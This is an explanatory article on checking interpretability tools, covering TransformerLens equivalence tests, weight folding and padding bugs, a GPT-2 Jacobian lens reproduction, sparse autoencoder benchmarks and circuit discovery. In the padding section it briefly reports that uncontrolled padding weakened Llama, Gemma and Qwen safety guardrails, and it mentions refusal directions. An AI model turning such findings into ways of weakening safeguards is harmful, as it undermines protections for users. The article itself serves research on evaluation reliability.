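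The length of the test prompt also affects which errors the comparison can detect. The maintainers' quick check runs both models on a single start token. That token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1, whatever the queries and keys are. The check therefore can't detect an error in the queries, the keys or the rotation that encodes position. Yet a wrong rotation setting comes first on the maintainers' list of common causes of mismatches, and TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a corrected rotation setting for Llama 3.1 in version 2.8.1. After the quick check, the maintainers recommend testing prompts of 5 to 10 tokens and then longer ones.

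Wrapping the original code makes matching outputs easier to achieve but less informative. If the original model does all the computing, the outputs will match even when a hook records the wrong activation. For some architectures, however, TransformerLens still recomputes attention with its own code, so comparing outputs does test that code. On Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, it paired the wrong numbers in the rotation, which changed the logits by up to 13.6.

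Dumas' nnterp library, which also wraps original models, runs its tests when a model loads, so they cover the exact model and package version in use. TransformerLens' registry listed 15,585 supported models in July 2026, but only 1,109 had passed its verification. However, nnterp's test that attention weights sum to 1 would not catch a wrong rotation, because softmax outputs sum to 1 whatever the scores are.

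### Perfect scores with faulty weights

A model can also get a high verification score when a relevant test never ran. In a large batch of adapters added in 2026, StarCoder2 and GLM both scored 100% in the phase for processed weights, even though processing the weights crashed GLM and made StarCoder2 produce the wrong outputs. The two equivalence tests that would have exercised this code needed the older implementation as a reference, which the developers had turned off for the batch. If the tests had run, StarCoder2 would have failed only narrowly, with a log-probability error of 0.0322 against a tolerance of 0.03. The fix reduced the error to less than 0.000001.

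Another architecture in the batch, AFMoE, scored 100% in the first three phases on a tiny model with random weights. On a real model with 6 billion parameters, weight processing raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87, while the other phases passed. The maintainers attributed the failure to the architecture's extra normalisation layers and turned off part of the processing. New models usually start with normalisation scales of 1, and moving a scale of 1 elsewhere changes nothing, which may explain why the tiny model passed.

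Breaking the code on purpose is one way to check that a test can fail. The developers did this for FalconMamba, which applies an extra normalisation inside its layers. When their test hides the setting for that step, the difference from the original model's numbers rises from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001.

### Equal outputs, different activations

Weight processing can also cause trouble even when it works correctly. Before each attention or MLP block, the model normalises the residual stream vector and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The block then multiplies the result by a weight matrix. A library can fold the scale into that matrix, which simplifies some analyses and leaves the model's output unchanged.

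Take a normalised activation (1, 2), a scale of (2, 0.5) and a next layer that adds the two entries:

| | Original weights | Folded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activation recorded after the normalisation layer | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Next weights | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Output | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The two versions pass an equivalence test on their outputs, but a direction found in one is wrong in the other. If the difference between two group averages is (2, 1) with the original weights, it is (1, 2) with the folded ones, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Adding the wrong direction would still provide 80% of the intended shift, and removing it would take out 64% of the component. A developer could easily mistake this for a correct but weaker effect.

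Folding affects activations recorded after the normalisation, whereas centring changes the residual stream itself. Standard layer normalisation begins by subtracting the average of a vector's entries, so a library can subtract it earlier, when each component writes to the stream. The vector (3, 1) then becomes (1, −1), and every later block still receives the same input. This works only if every block that reads the stream subtracts the average. The first layer of the Ettin models reads the stream without normalisation, so the TransformerLens maintainers turned centring off for that architecture.

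The library can also centre the logits, for example changing (5, 3, 1) to (2, 0, −2). The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. A test that compares raw logits would report a mismatch, but one that compares log-probabilities would pass.

Version 2 of TransformerLens folded and centred weights by default, but version 3 keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. According to the migration guide, this is the biggest change in behaviour. Since the old hook names still work, a script can load a direction saved with version 2 and apply it in version 3 without an error, even though the activations have changed.

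Neither raw nor folded weights suit every analysis. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, raw weights give wrong results when researchers attribute logits to individual components. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a library that decodes predictions from intermediate layers, turns folding off because the library applies the final normalisation itself. Anyone who publishes a direction as a known effect should therefore state the library version and processing options.

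### Padding, start tokens and layer order

Outputs that match when a prompt is run alone may not match when it is run in a batch. Prompts in a batch must have equal length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and a mask that excludes those tokens from attention. For text generation, the padding goes on the left so that the last real token stays at the end.

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, so four padding tokens on the left move the first word from position 0 to position 4 unless the program numbers the positions separately. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi tried this with "Hello, my dog is cute". The padding changed a sensible continuation about a puppy into repeated "hello"s, even though the mask was correct. Someone replied that the missing position numbers were the cause. In *Batch generation with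 GPT2*, the developer of a fix explains that Hugging Face's own generation function had not supplied these numbers either.

TransformerLens has had similar problems. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists a bug report, still open in early 2025, about padding on a different side from Hugging Face. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen later found that prompts gave different results in a batch than alone. A proposed change to TransformerLens fixed this for left padding, but the difference came back when louislichen used ReplacementModel, a tool that replaces parts of the model with more interpretable networks. The cause remained unknown.

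Padding can also distort a known effect. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) added controlled amounts of padding to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to study what happens when code doesn't fully mask it. Even small amounts shifted the models' internal representations, and padding weakened their safety guardrails. Suppose a developer looks for a refusal direction using harmful prompts that are shorter than the harmless ones. The harmful prompts would get more padding, and if the code didn't fully mask it, its effect would become part of the direction.

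The original code may be wrong too. *Bug Report* (atbolsh, 2026) describes a Gemma 4 prompt whose predicted next token became an audio marker when it had exactly seven padding tokens on the left. Neighbouring amounts caused no problem, and two versions of the Transformers package gave identical results. If the report is right, a library that wraps this code would reproduce the fault and still pass an equivalence test. A better test would run the prompt alone, then with several amounts of padding, and compare the results at the real tokens.

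Upgrading the transformers library may change a model's outputs at padding positions even when its other outputs stay the same. A user reports this for versions 4.39.2 and 4.48.0 in *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*. A script that averages activations over every position, including padding, could therefore give a different direction after an upgrade.

Start tokens cause errors earlier, when the library converts text to tokens. Some models don't use a start token, so TransformerLens' default of adding one is wrong for them. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9 turned this default off for the Bloom models, version 2.10 made the same change in their configuration, and version 2.11 turned it off for Qwen. Qwen2.5-VL also has no start token, and in version 3 the library inserted the marker that ends a chat turn instead. The model generated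 nothing until the developers fixed the bug.

Configuration files are not always reliable. Cohere's is set not to add a start token, but its tokenizer adds one anyway, so TransformerLens' maintainers recommend running the tokenizer and checking the result. An equivalence test that gives both models the same token IDs would miss all of these errors because it skips tokenization.

Some errors appear only on long prompts. Gemma 2 alternates between global attention layers and local attention layers, which attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. Another bug report open in early 2025 concerned whether TransformerLens had these layers in the right order. Both orders give the same output on a prompt shorter than the local limit, so the usual test on a short prompt would pass either way.

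### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

When a known effect fails to appear, equivalence tests can make a bug a less likely explanation, but they may not reveal the actual cause. A 2026 attempt to reproduce Anthropic's Jacobian lens on GPT-2 is an example.

The lens builds on an older method, the logit lens, which takes the residual stream h after an intermediate layer and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix U. The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The Jacobian lens first multiplies h by a matrix J, which estimates how small changes at that layer affect the final layer on average:

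**logit lens = U × norm(h)**

**Jacobian lens = U × norm(Jh)**

Anthropic's researchers argue that J corrects for changes between layers in how the model represents information, and that the lens reveals concepts the model is ready to put into words. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the key claims and predicts that the lens will be useful but limited.

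The person who attempted the reproduction, a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, made two checks. The first set J to the identity matrix, which should make the two lenses the same, and their outputs matched exactly. The second, run in float64, compared the computed gradients with the effect of small changes to the network. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

On 60 new prompts, the Jacobian lens still ranked the token that GPT-2 small would predict lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. That token's median rank was between 1 and 43 with the logit lens, but in the thousands at early layers with the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, a test that should suit it better. On GPT-2 medium, the write-up reports that the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks given are 221 for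 the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, so it appears to have done slightly worse.

The code could still have a bug. The identity check replaces J with the identity matrix, so it can't show whether the code estimates J correctly. It also can't detect code that applies the transpose of J, because the identity matrix is its own transpose. The gradient check tests the derivatives, but not necessarily how the code averages them or applies the result. There is no evidence that any of these errors occurred, but comparing the finished J with the one from Anthropic's released code, on the same prompts, would have tested for all of them.

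The settings are a more likely suspect. The first attempt estimated J from 30 sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, though using 150 changed little. A setting called skip_first, which apparently leaves out the first tokens of each sequence, mattered much more:

| skip_first | Mean of the median ranks at early layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

The lens still lost at every layer with all three values. But the rank improved by a factor of 4.3 in the first step and 4.7 in the second, so it showed no sign of levelling off when the search stopped.

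The effect may also be absent or weak in GPT-2. TransformerLens' developers test their own Jacobian lens by looking for a characteristic pattern across the layers of other models, with GPT-2 small as a negative control. That pattern differs from the next-token ranking, but this use of GPT-2 small suggests that it was a poor choice for a positive control. In a separate reproduction on larger models, replacing a "France" direction with a "China" one changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. A control using Germany also produced "Beijing" in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but not in one with 7 billion. The logit lens is also a strong competitor on GPT-2, where Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that it works reasonably well.

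Bayes' rule shows how little the failure does to separate these explanations. The probabilities below are invented:

| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of failing | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code and settings, effect present in GPT-2 | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| Bug | 10% | 90% | 16% |
| Wrong setting | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| Effect absent in GPT-2 | 30% | 95% | 50% |

The failure nearly rules out the first explanation, but it leaves the relative probabilities of the other three almost unchanged because each predicts a failure. Running Anthropic's code on GPT-2 with the same prompts and settings would help distinguish them. If it succeeded, the new code would probably have a bug. If it failed too, the next step would be to run the new code on a larger model where others have found the effect.

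Changing the method until it passes is riskier. When the beginner kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top guesses across all 60 prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so this lens could rank well while revealing almost nothing about individual prompts.

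## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features

The failed reproduction of the Jacobian lens was hard to interpret partly because GPT-2 may not have the effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from directions they choose in advance. These planted features are especially useful for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. But a planted feature is a good positive control only if a working SAE would find it, and most SAEs in recent experiments did not find the planted features.

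### The SAE objective

Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then have to overlap, which causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition, and they use SAEs to separate the overlapping features.

Given an activation x, the SAE's encoder computes a number z for each latent, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction d by its z and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂:

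**z = f(W x + b)**

**x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant**

W and b are learned weights, and f sets negative or small values to zero. The classic training objective is to minimise

**average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)**

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the sum penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term refers to the model's actual features, but researchers hope that an SAE has to find those features to be both sparse and accurate.

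Newer designs control sparsity in other ways:

- TopK keeps the k largest latent activations for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest in a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero when its value is below a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it.

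### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

To make a synthetic activation, a researcher chooses feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on, decides at random which are active, gives each active one a strength c, and adds them up. Two measures then describe how well an SAE did:

**explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − mean x‖²)**

**recovery of a feature = its highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction**

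Explained variance can be high even when feature recovery is low. Suppose the planted features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they have strength 1 whenever they fire, and they usually fire together. The SAE has only one latent, along (0.71, 0.71), and reconstructs each input as well as that direction allows.

| Input | Number of inputs | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 45 | (1, 1) | 0 |
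| (0, 0) | 45 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The squared errors add up to 5. The mean input is (0.5, 0.5), and every input is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so the squared distances add up to 50. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 5/50 = 90%. But the latent's cosine similarity with each feature is only 0.71, so with a threshold of 0.8 the SAE has recovered neither feature.

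### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

The mismatch in this example depends on the features firing together. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar mismatch with features that fire independently. They planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. Earlier synthetic tests typically used SAEs with only about twice as many latents as dimensions.

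In one version of the data, every feature fired on 1 in 160 inputs. In the other, the rates ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, because features in real models seem to vary greatly in frequency.

| Design | Recovered, equal rates | Recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

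With equal rates, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal rates, each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. The closest of 3,200 random latents would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a planted feature, so matches above 0.8 are very unlikely to occur by chance.

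When features fired at unequal rates, the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent ones. Explained variance did not reveal this, partly because rare features account for so few of the firings. The most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% produce about 99%, so an SAE that misses the rarer half loses almost no reconstruction accuracy.

That can't explain the failures with equal rates, where every feature matters equally. Crowding may partly explain them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review results showing that sparse optimisation can recover features if the number of dimensions is roughly proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor. Here a common form of that estimate gives 20 × ln(3,200 ÷ 20), or about 101 dimensions, before multiplying by a constant. The data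 has only 100, so even someone who knew all the planted directions might struggle to work out which 20 were active. However, TopK's success shows that an SAE can learn the directions from such data.

### A larger dictionary with related features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and an average of 34 active at once. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time. This imitates how a text about a golden retriever is also about a dog, while a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The benchmark also includes weak correlations between features, and some features fire much more often than others.

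The standard SAE for this benchmark has only 4,096 latents, because researchers expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents. The benchmark matches each latent with a different feature, and the score is the average cosine similarity of the 4,096 pairs. One-to-one matching keeps one latent from counting for several features, as the latent at (0.71, 0.71) could under the simpler measure. A separate F1 score measures how reliably each latent fires when, and only when, its feature does.

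Of the five designs tested, Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, at about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed their inputs best but recovered the planted features poorly. With the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. Their flexibility in choosing latents apparently let them exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

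Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the benchmark resembles real models because several known patterns reappear in it. Matryoshka SAEs also do well on concept tests with language models despite poor reconstruction, and SAEs do worse than supervised classifiers in both settings. This is some evidence that the benchmark can predict which designs will do better on real models, but the same ranking can have different causes in each setting. The benchmark assumes that every feature is a linear direction, and nobody knows the right number of features, firing rates or correlations for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

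They also describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, meaning that a design that fails when its assumptions hold is very unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that realistic correlations would only make their task harder. But synthetic data can also be harder than real activations in some respects. Korznikov and colleagues' data has 0.2 active features per dimension, compared with 0.04 in the benchmark. If real models have fewer active features per dimension than Korznikov and colleagues' data, an SAE's failure on that data is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real model.

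### Why TopK did so much better

TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit applies to each input or to the whole batch. BatchTopK might seem better suited to the synthetic data with equal rates, because the number of active features varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, while TopK always allows exactly 20. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports consistently better reconstruction with BatchTopK than with TopK on real activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

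Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves training fewer ways to reconstruct the data with the wrong directions. In the forum post *BatchTopK*, applying BatchTopK's rule to an SAE trained with TopK, or the reverse, gave poor results, which supports the idea that the limit matters during training. But this doesn't rule out poor tuning or a bug in the 2026 comparison. A bug confined to the BatchTopK code would not explain why JumpReLU failed too, although a fault in a shared training loop might affect several designs.

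Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench with the same training settings. The table gives the average highest cosine similarity between planted and learned directions.

| Design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Allowing more active latents helped every design, so tuning matters. But tuning doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because TopK with 20 active latents still beat every other design with 100.

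Matryoshka came last in this comparison, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it matched the planted features best. The teams used different similarity measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the different rankings on the same benchmark suggest that training settings or the similarity measure can determine which design looks best.

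No published experiment appears to have settled the question, but two simple tests would help. The first is to train BatchTopK and TopK on batches of one input. Both then keep the same latents, so two implementations that start from the same weights should make identical updates. If they don't, the cause is a bug or some other difference in the training code. The second test is to start BatchTopK from the planted directions. If it stays there, the usual random start is probably the problem, but if it moves away, the objective favours other directions.

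### A grid with no full recoveries

Plascencia had even less success finding planted features in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (September 2026). The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with between 4 and 8 active on average. Plascencia trained SAEs with the classic penalty and varied its strength, the number of latents, and the share of features in parent–child pairs. Theory suggested that an SAE might merge a child with its parent.

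Plascencia ran 200 SAEs on ten of the grid's 165 combinations of settings, following a protocol from an earlier research agenda, and then 3,300 on the whole grid using ordinary minibatch training. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged a pair. In the 200 protocol runs, reconstruction was almost perfect, but the median feature's best cosine similarity averaged only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings.

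The criterion was strict, since each of the 256 features needed its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. But even under the best settings, only 3.6% of the features had such a latent on average.

The good reconstruction is less surprising given how many latents were active. The published densities imply that an average of 75 to 123 latents were active per input, counting very weak activations, in a space with only 64 dimensions. With that many directions, an SAE can reconstruct most inputs without using the planted ones. The penalty didn't make the SAEs sparse, and the strongest setting mainly made the activations smaller. TopK would have limited the number of active latents directly, but the protocol didn't include it.

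Plascencia made a good case that the cause was not a bug. The gradients matched those from an independent implementation to within 10⁻¹². Doubling the training length under the most promising settings raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, and minibatch training reached 0.739. The result therefore probably reflects the classic SAE's limits on this kind of data. Plascencia doesn't claim that recovery is impossible, and theory suggests that sparse coding can recover such features in principle.

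### Telling a faulty trainer from a limited method

A developer testing an SAE trainer learns very little from a failure on data where correct code also fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct BatchTopK code fails on the 3,200-feature data 99% of the time and faulty code always fails. A failure is then only 1.01 times as likely with faulty code as with correct code, so it barely changes the odds that the developer's code is correct.

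TopK on the equal-rate data is much more informative. If correct code succeeds 95% of the time and faulty code 5%, a success multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 19, and a failure divides them by 19. Since the 99.9% recovery comes from one team, a developer should ideally run that team's code first to confirm that it succeeds on the same data.

To test a new BatchTopK trainer, the developer needs an easier problem. They could plant fewer features than dimensions, make the features' directions perpendicular, and activate only a few at a time. If an established library recovers these features and the new trainer doesn't, the new trainer is probably at fault. The developer can then add features until the established library starts to fail. A correct new trainer should start to fail at about the same point, so checking this is a stronger test than a single success on an easy problem.

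The recovery score needs its own controls. If the developer scores the planted directions in place of the SAE's learned ones, every feature should score 1. Random directions should score about 0.35 on the 3,200-feature data. These checks take seconds, require no training, and would catch scoring code that compares the wrong rows or doesn't normalise the vectors.

### Partly random SAEs on a real model

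With a real language model, researchers can't compare an SAE's latents with the true features, so they rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures could distinguish ordinary SAEs from ones with random parts. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents, and compared them with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder kept its random directions, while the encoder learned.
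- The soft-frozen decoder could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder kept its random weights, while the decoder and activation thresholds learned.

Besides explained variance, they used two measures that apply to all the baselines. Probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures how well an edit changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The table shows BatchTopK results averaged over three runs.

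| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The researchers also measured automated interpretability. One language model described what activated a latent, and another used the description to guess which of 100 texts would activate it. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

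Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on these measures is somewhat too strong, because no single baseline did so on all of them. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, but the differences were often small. In layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

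The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. The researchers calculate that its latents have almost no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. But a latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting vector can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that vector. As with refusal directions, 0.6 can be enough to change the model's behaviour. When the researchers required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting vector, which limits the similarity to a perpendicular feature to about 0.31, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. This supports their main point that the scores depend surprisingly little on the directions.

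### An audit of the benchmark metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations. Two of them, SCR and TPP, performed especially badly. Both remove a chosen number of latents, usually 10, and measure the effect on a classifier.

In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researcher trains a classifier to recognise a profession from texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the classifier may rely on gender. The researcher then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced texts. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each profession. The researcher removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether its accuracy falls more than that of the others.

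Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds, followed four SAEs through training, and compared scores with planted features for 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. The table includes sparse probing, one of the better metrics, for comparison. The correlations are between SAE rankings, so 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | Sparse probing | TPP | SCR |
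|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between seeds, relative to the average score | 0.3–1.2% | 39% with 10 latents | 4.4% with 10 latents |
| Change as training continues | Rises | Rises with 10 latents, falls with 50 or more | Falls for two of four SAEs with 10 latents, for all with 50 or more |
| Correlation with recovery of planted features | 0.49 to 0.87 | −0.03 with 10 latents, 0.60 with 500 | 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.64 with 500 |

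Noise alone can make a comparison useless. When TPP removed 50 latents, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 before a researcher could be reasonably confident that one was better.

More seeds would reduce the noise but wouldn't make the metrics valid. Chanin built an oracle SAE from 4,096 of the planted directions and their exact activations. With 10 latents removed, it still scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP also tracked recovery better when the classifiers were for features that the SAEs were too small to represent, although those features should have served as a negative control.

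A likely reason is that both metrics remove a fixed number of latents. In a perfect SAE, one latent might contain everything about gender, so removing 500 would also delete 499 unrelated ones. An SAE that spreads gender across hundreds of latents would lose fewer unrelated latents. This would also explain why scores fall during training, as latents become more specific.

Sparse probing can also fail to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. When probes used 16 latents to detect a single planted feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

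Chanin also made two damaged versions of a real SAE from Gemma-2-2B, one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents and one with random weights but the same average number of active latents. RAVEL is the causal editing test described earlier.

| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | TPP | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
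| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability could not detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the encoder's output. A library with an indexing bug that paired each latent with another latent's direction would get the same scores as a correct one. A researcher who steered the model with a "French" latent would then be adding an unrelated direction.

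SCR and RAVEL clearly detected the damage, even though SCR is bad at ranking SAEs. A metric that can't rank working SAEs can therefore still help catch a broken one. TPP's result is less convincing because the intact SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs, not much smaller than the drop of 0.042.

The frozen-decoder baseline's probing score of 0.692 doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones, because its encoder was still free to learn and probing doesn't use the decoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is the more relevant comparison for probing, and it scored 0.638, compared with 0.721 for the trained autoencoder.

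Before relying on these evaluations, Chanin compared some of the scores with published ones for the same SAE. All but one agreed to within 0.012, including SCR with 10 latents, at 0.287 compared with 0.284. This was a sensible check that the software was running as intended, but it could not have shown that SCR was a poor measure of SAE quality, because both numbers came from the same metric.

The audit also found a Gemma layer returning a tensor instead of a tuple, a change like the one Dumas' tests caught. This time RAVEL's code crashed on an index that didn't exist, so Chanin could fix the problem before it affected any results.

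### SAEs on untrained transformers

Besides checking whether an SAE recovers planted features, researchers can check whether it also appears to find learned concepts in an untrained transformer, which has none. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Across model sizes and layers, the SAE latents scored about as highly on automated interpretation as latents from trained models, and other quality measures were also broadly similar.

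The version published in 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, more cautiously reports that trained and randomised Pythia models get similar scores "in many settings", using several methods of randomisation. A commenter on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* said that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated interpretation method.

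As with the probes on untrained BERT, activations from a model with random weights still carry information about the input text, so a latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing about that word.

Interpretable latents therefore don't show that a library loaded the trained weights. Measuring how well the loaded model predicts ordinary text is a much better check.

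## Circuit-finding tools tested on known and planted circuits

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them, unlike a planted feature, which is a single direction. A circuit-finding tool can therefore identify the right attention heads but get the connections between them wrong. Developers have tested these tools on circuits that other researchers worked out by hand and, more recently, on circuits they planted themselves.

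The most popular hand-found circuit for testing these tools is the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the model does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes, but reported that their own tests pointed to gaps in the explanation.

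### Rediscovering a circuit edge by edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component. Because every component writes to the shared residual stream, almost any component can feed any later one, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards:

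1. It replaces the activation on one edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, where the task is absent.
2. It measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it keeps the edge.
4. It repeats this for every remaining edge.

One test used a circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. ACDC therefore added nothing spurious by that standard, but this result doesn't show how much it missed. A later study's version of the hand-found circuit has 235 edges. If the two teams counted edges in a similar way, ACDC found less than 30% of them.

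Conmy and colleagues measured both kinds of error by comparing edges one at a time. The true-positive rate is the share of the human circuit's edges that the tool finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. Changing the threshold gives a curve of one rate against the other, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect tool and about 0.5 for guessing.

A low false-positive rate can be misleading because most edges lie outside the circuit. The human IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in this format. A tool that wrongly included 5% of the other 31,000 would add about 1,550 edges, more than the whole circuit.

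ACDC beat two competing methods on three of five tasks, including IOI, but its results depended heavily on the settings. As a negative control, the researchers also ran the methods on networks whose weights they had reset. All the methods fitted the trained networks much better, but the two competitors could also partly fit circuits to the reset networks, especially when they replaced activations with zeros, so they may be more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

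### An answer key with mistakes

Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits identified by human researchers probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. Suppose a model has 100 edges and the human-identified circuit contains ten. A tool returns eight of those and four others, which gives a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Now suppose that three of the four extra edges really belong to the circuit and that the two the tool left out do nothing. The tool has then found all 11 real edges and made one mistake, so both rates understate its accuracy.

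When a tool's circuit differs from the one humans found, the tool is sometimes wrong. The IOI circuit includes "negative" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. A search that keeps only components that improve the model's performance will discard these heads. ACDC missed them when it optimised the gap between the two names' scores, and with its usual measure it found them only at very small thresholds.

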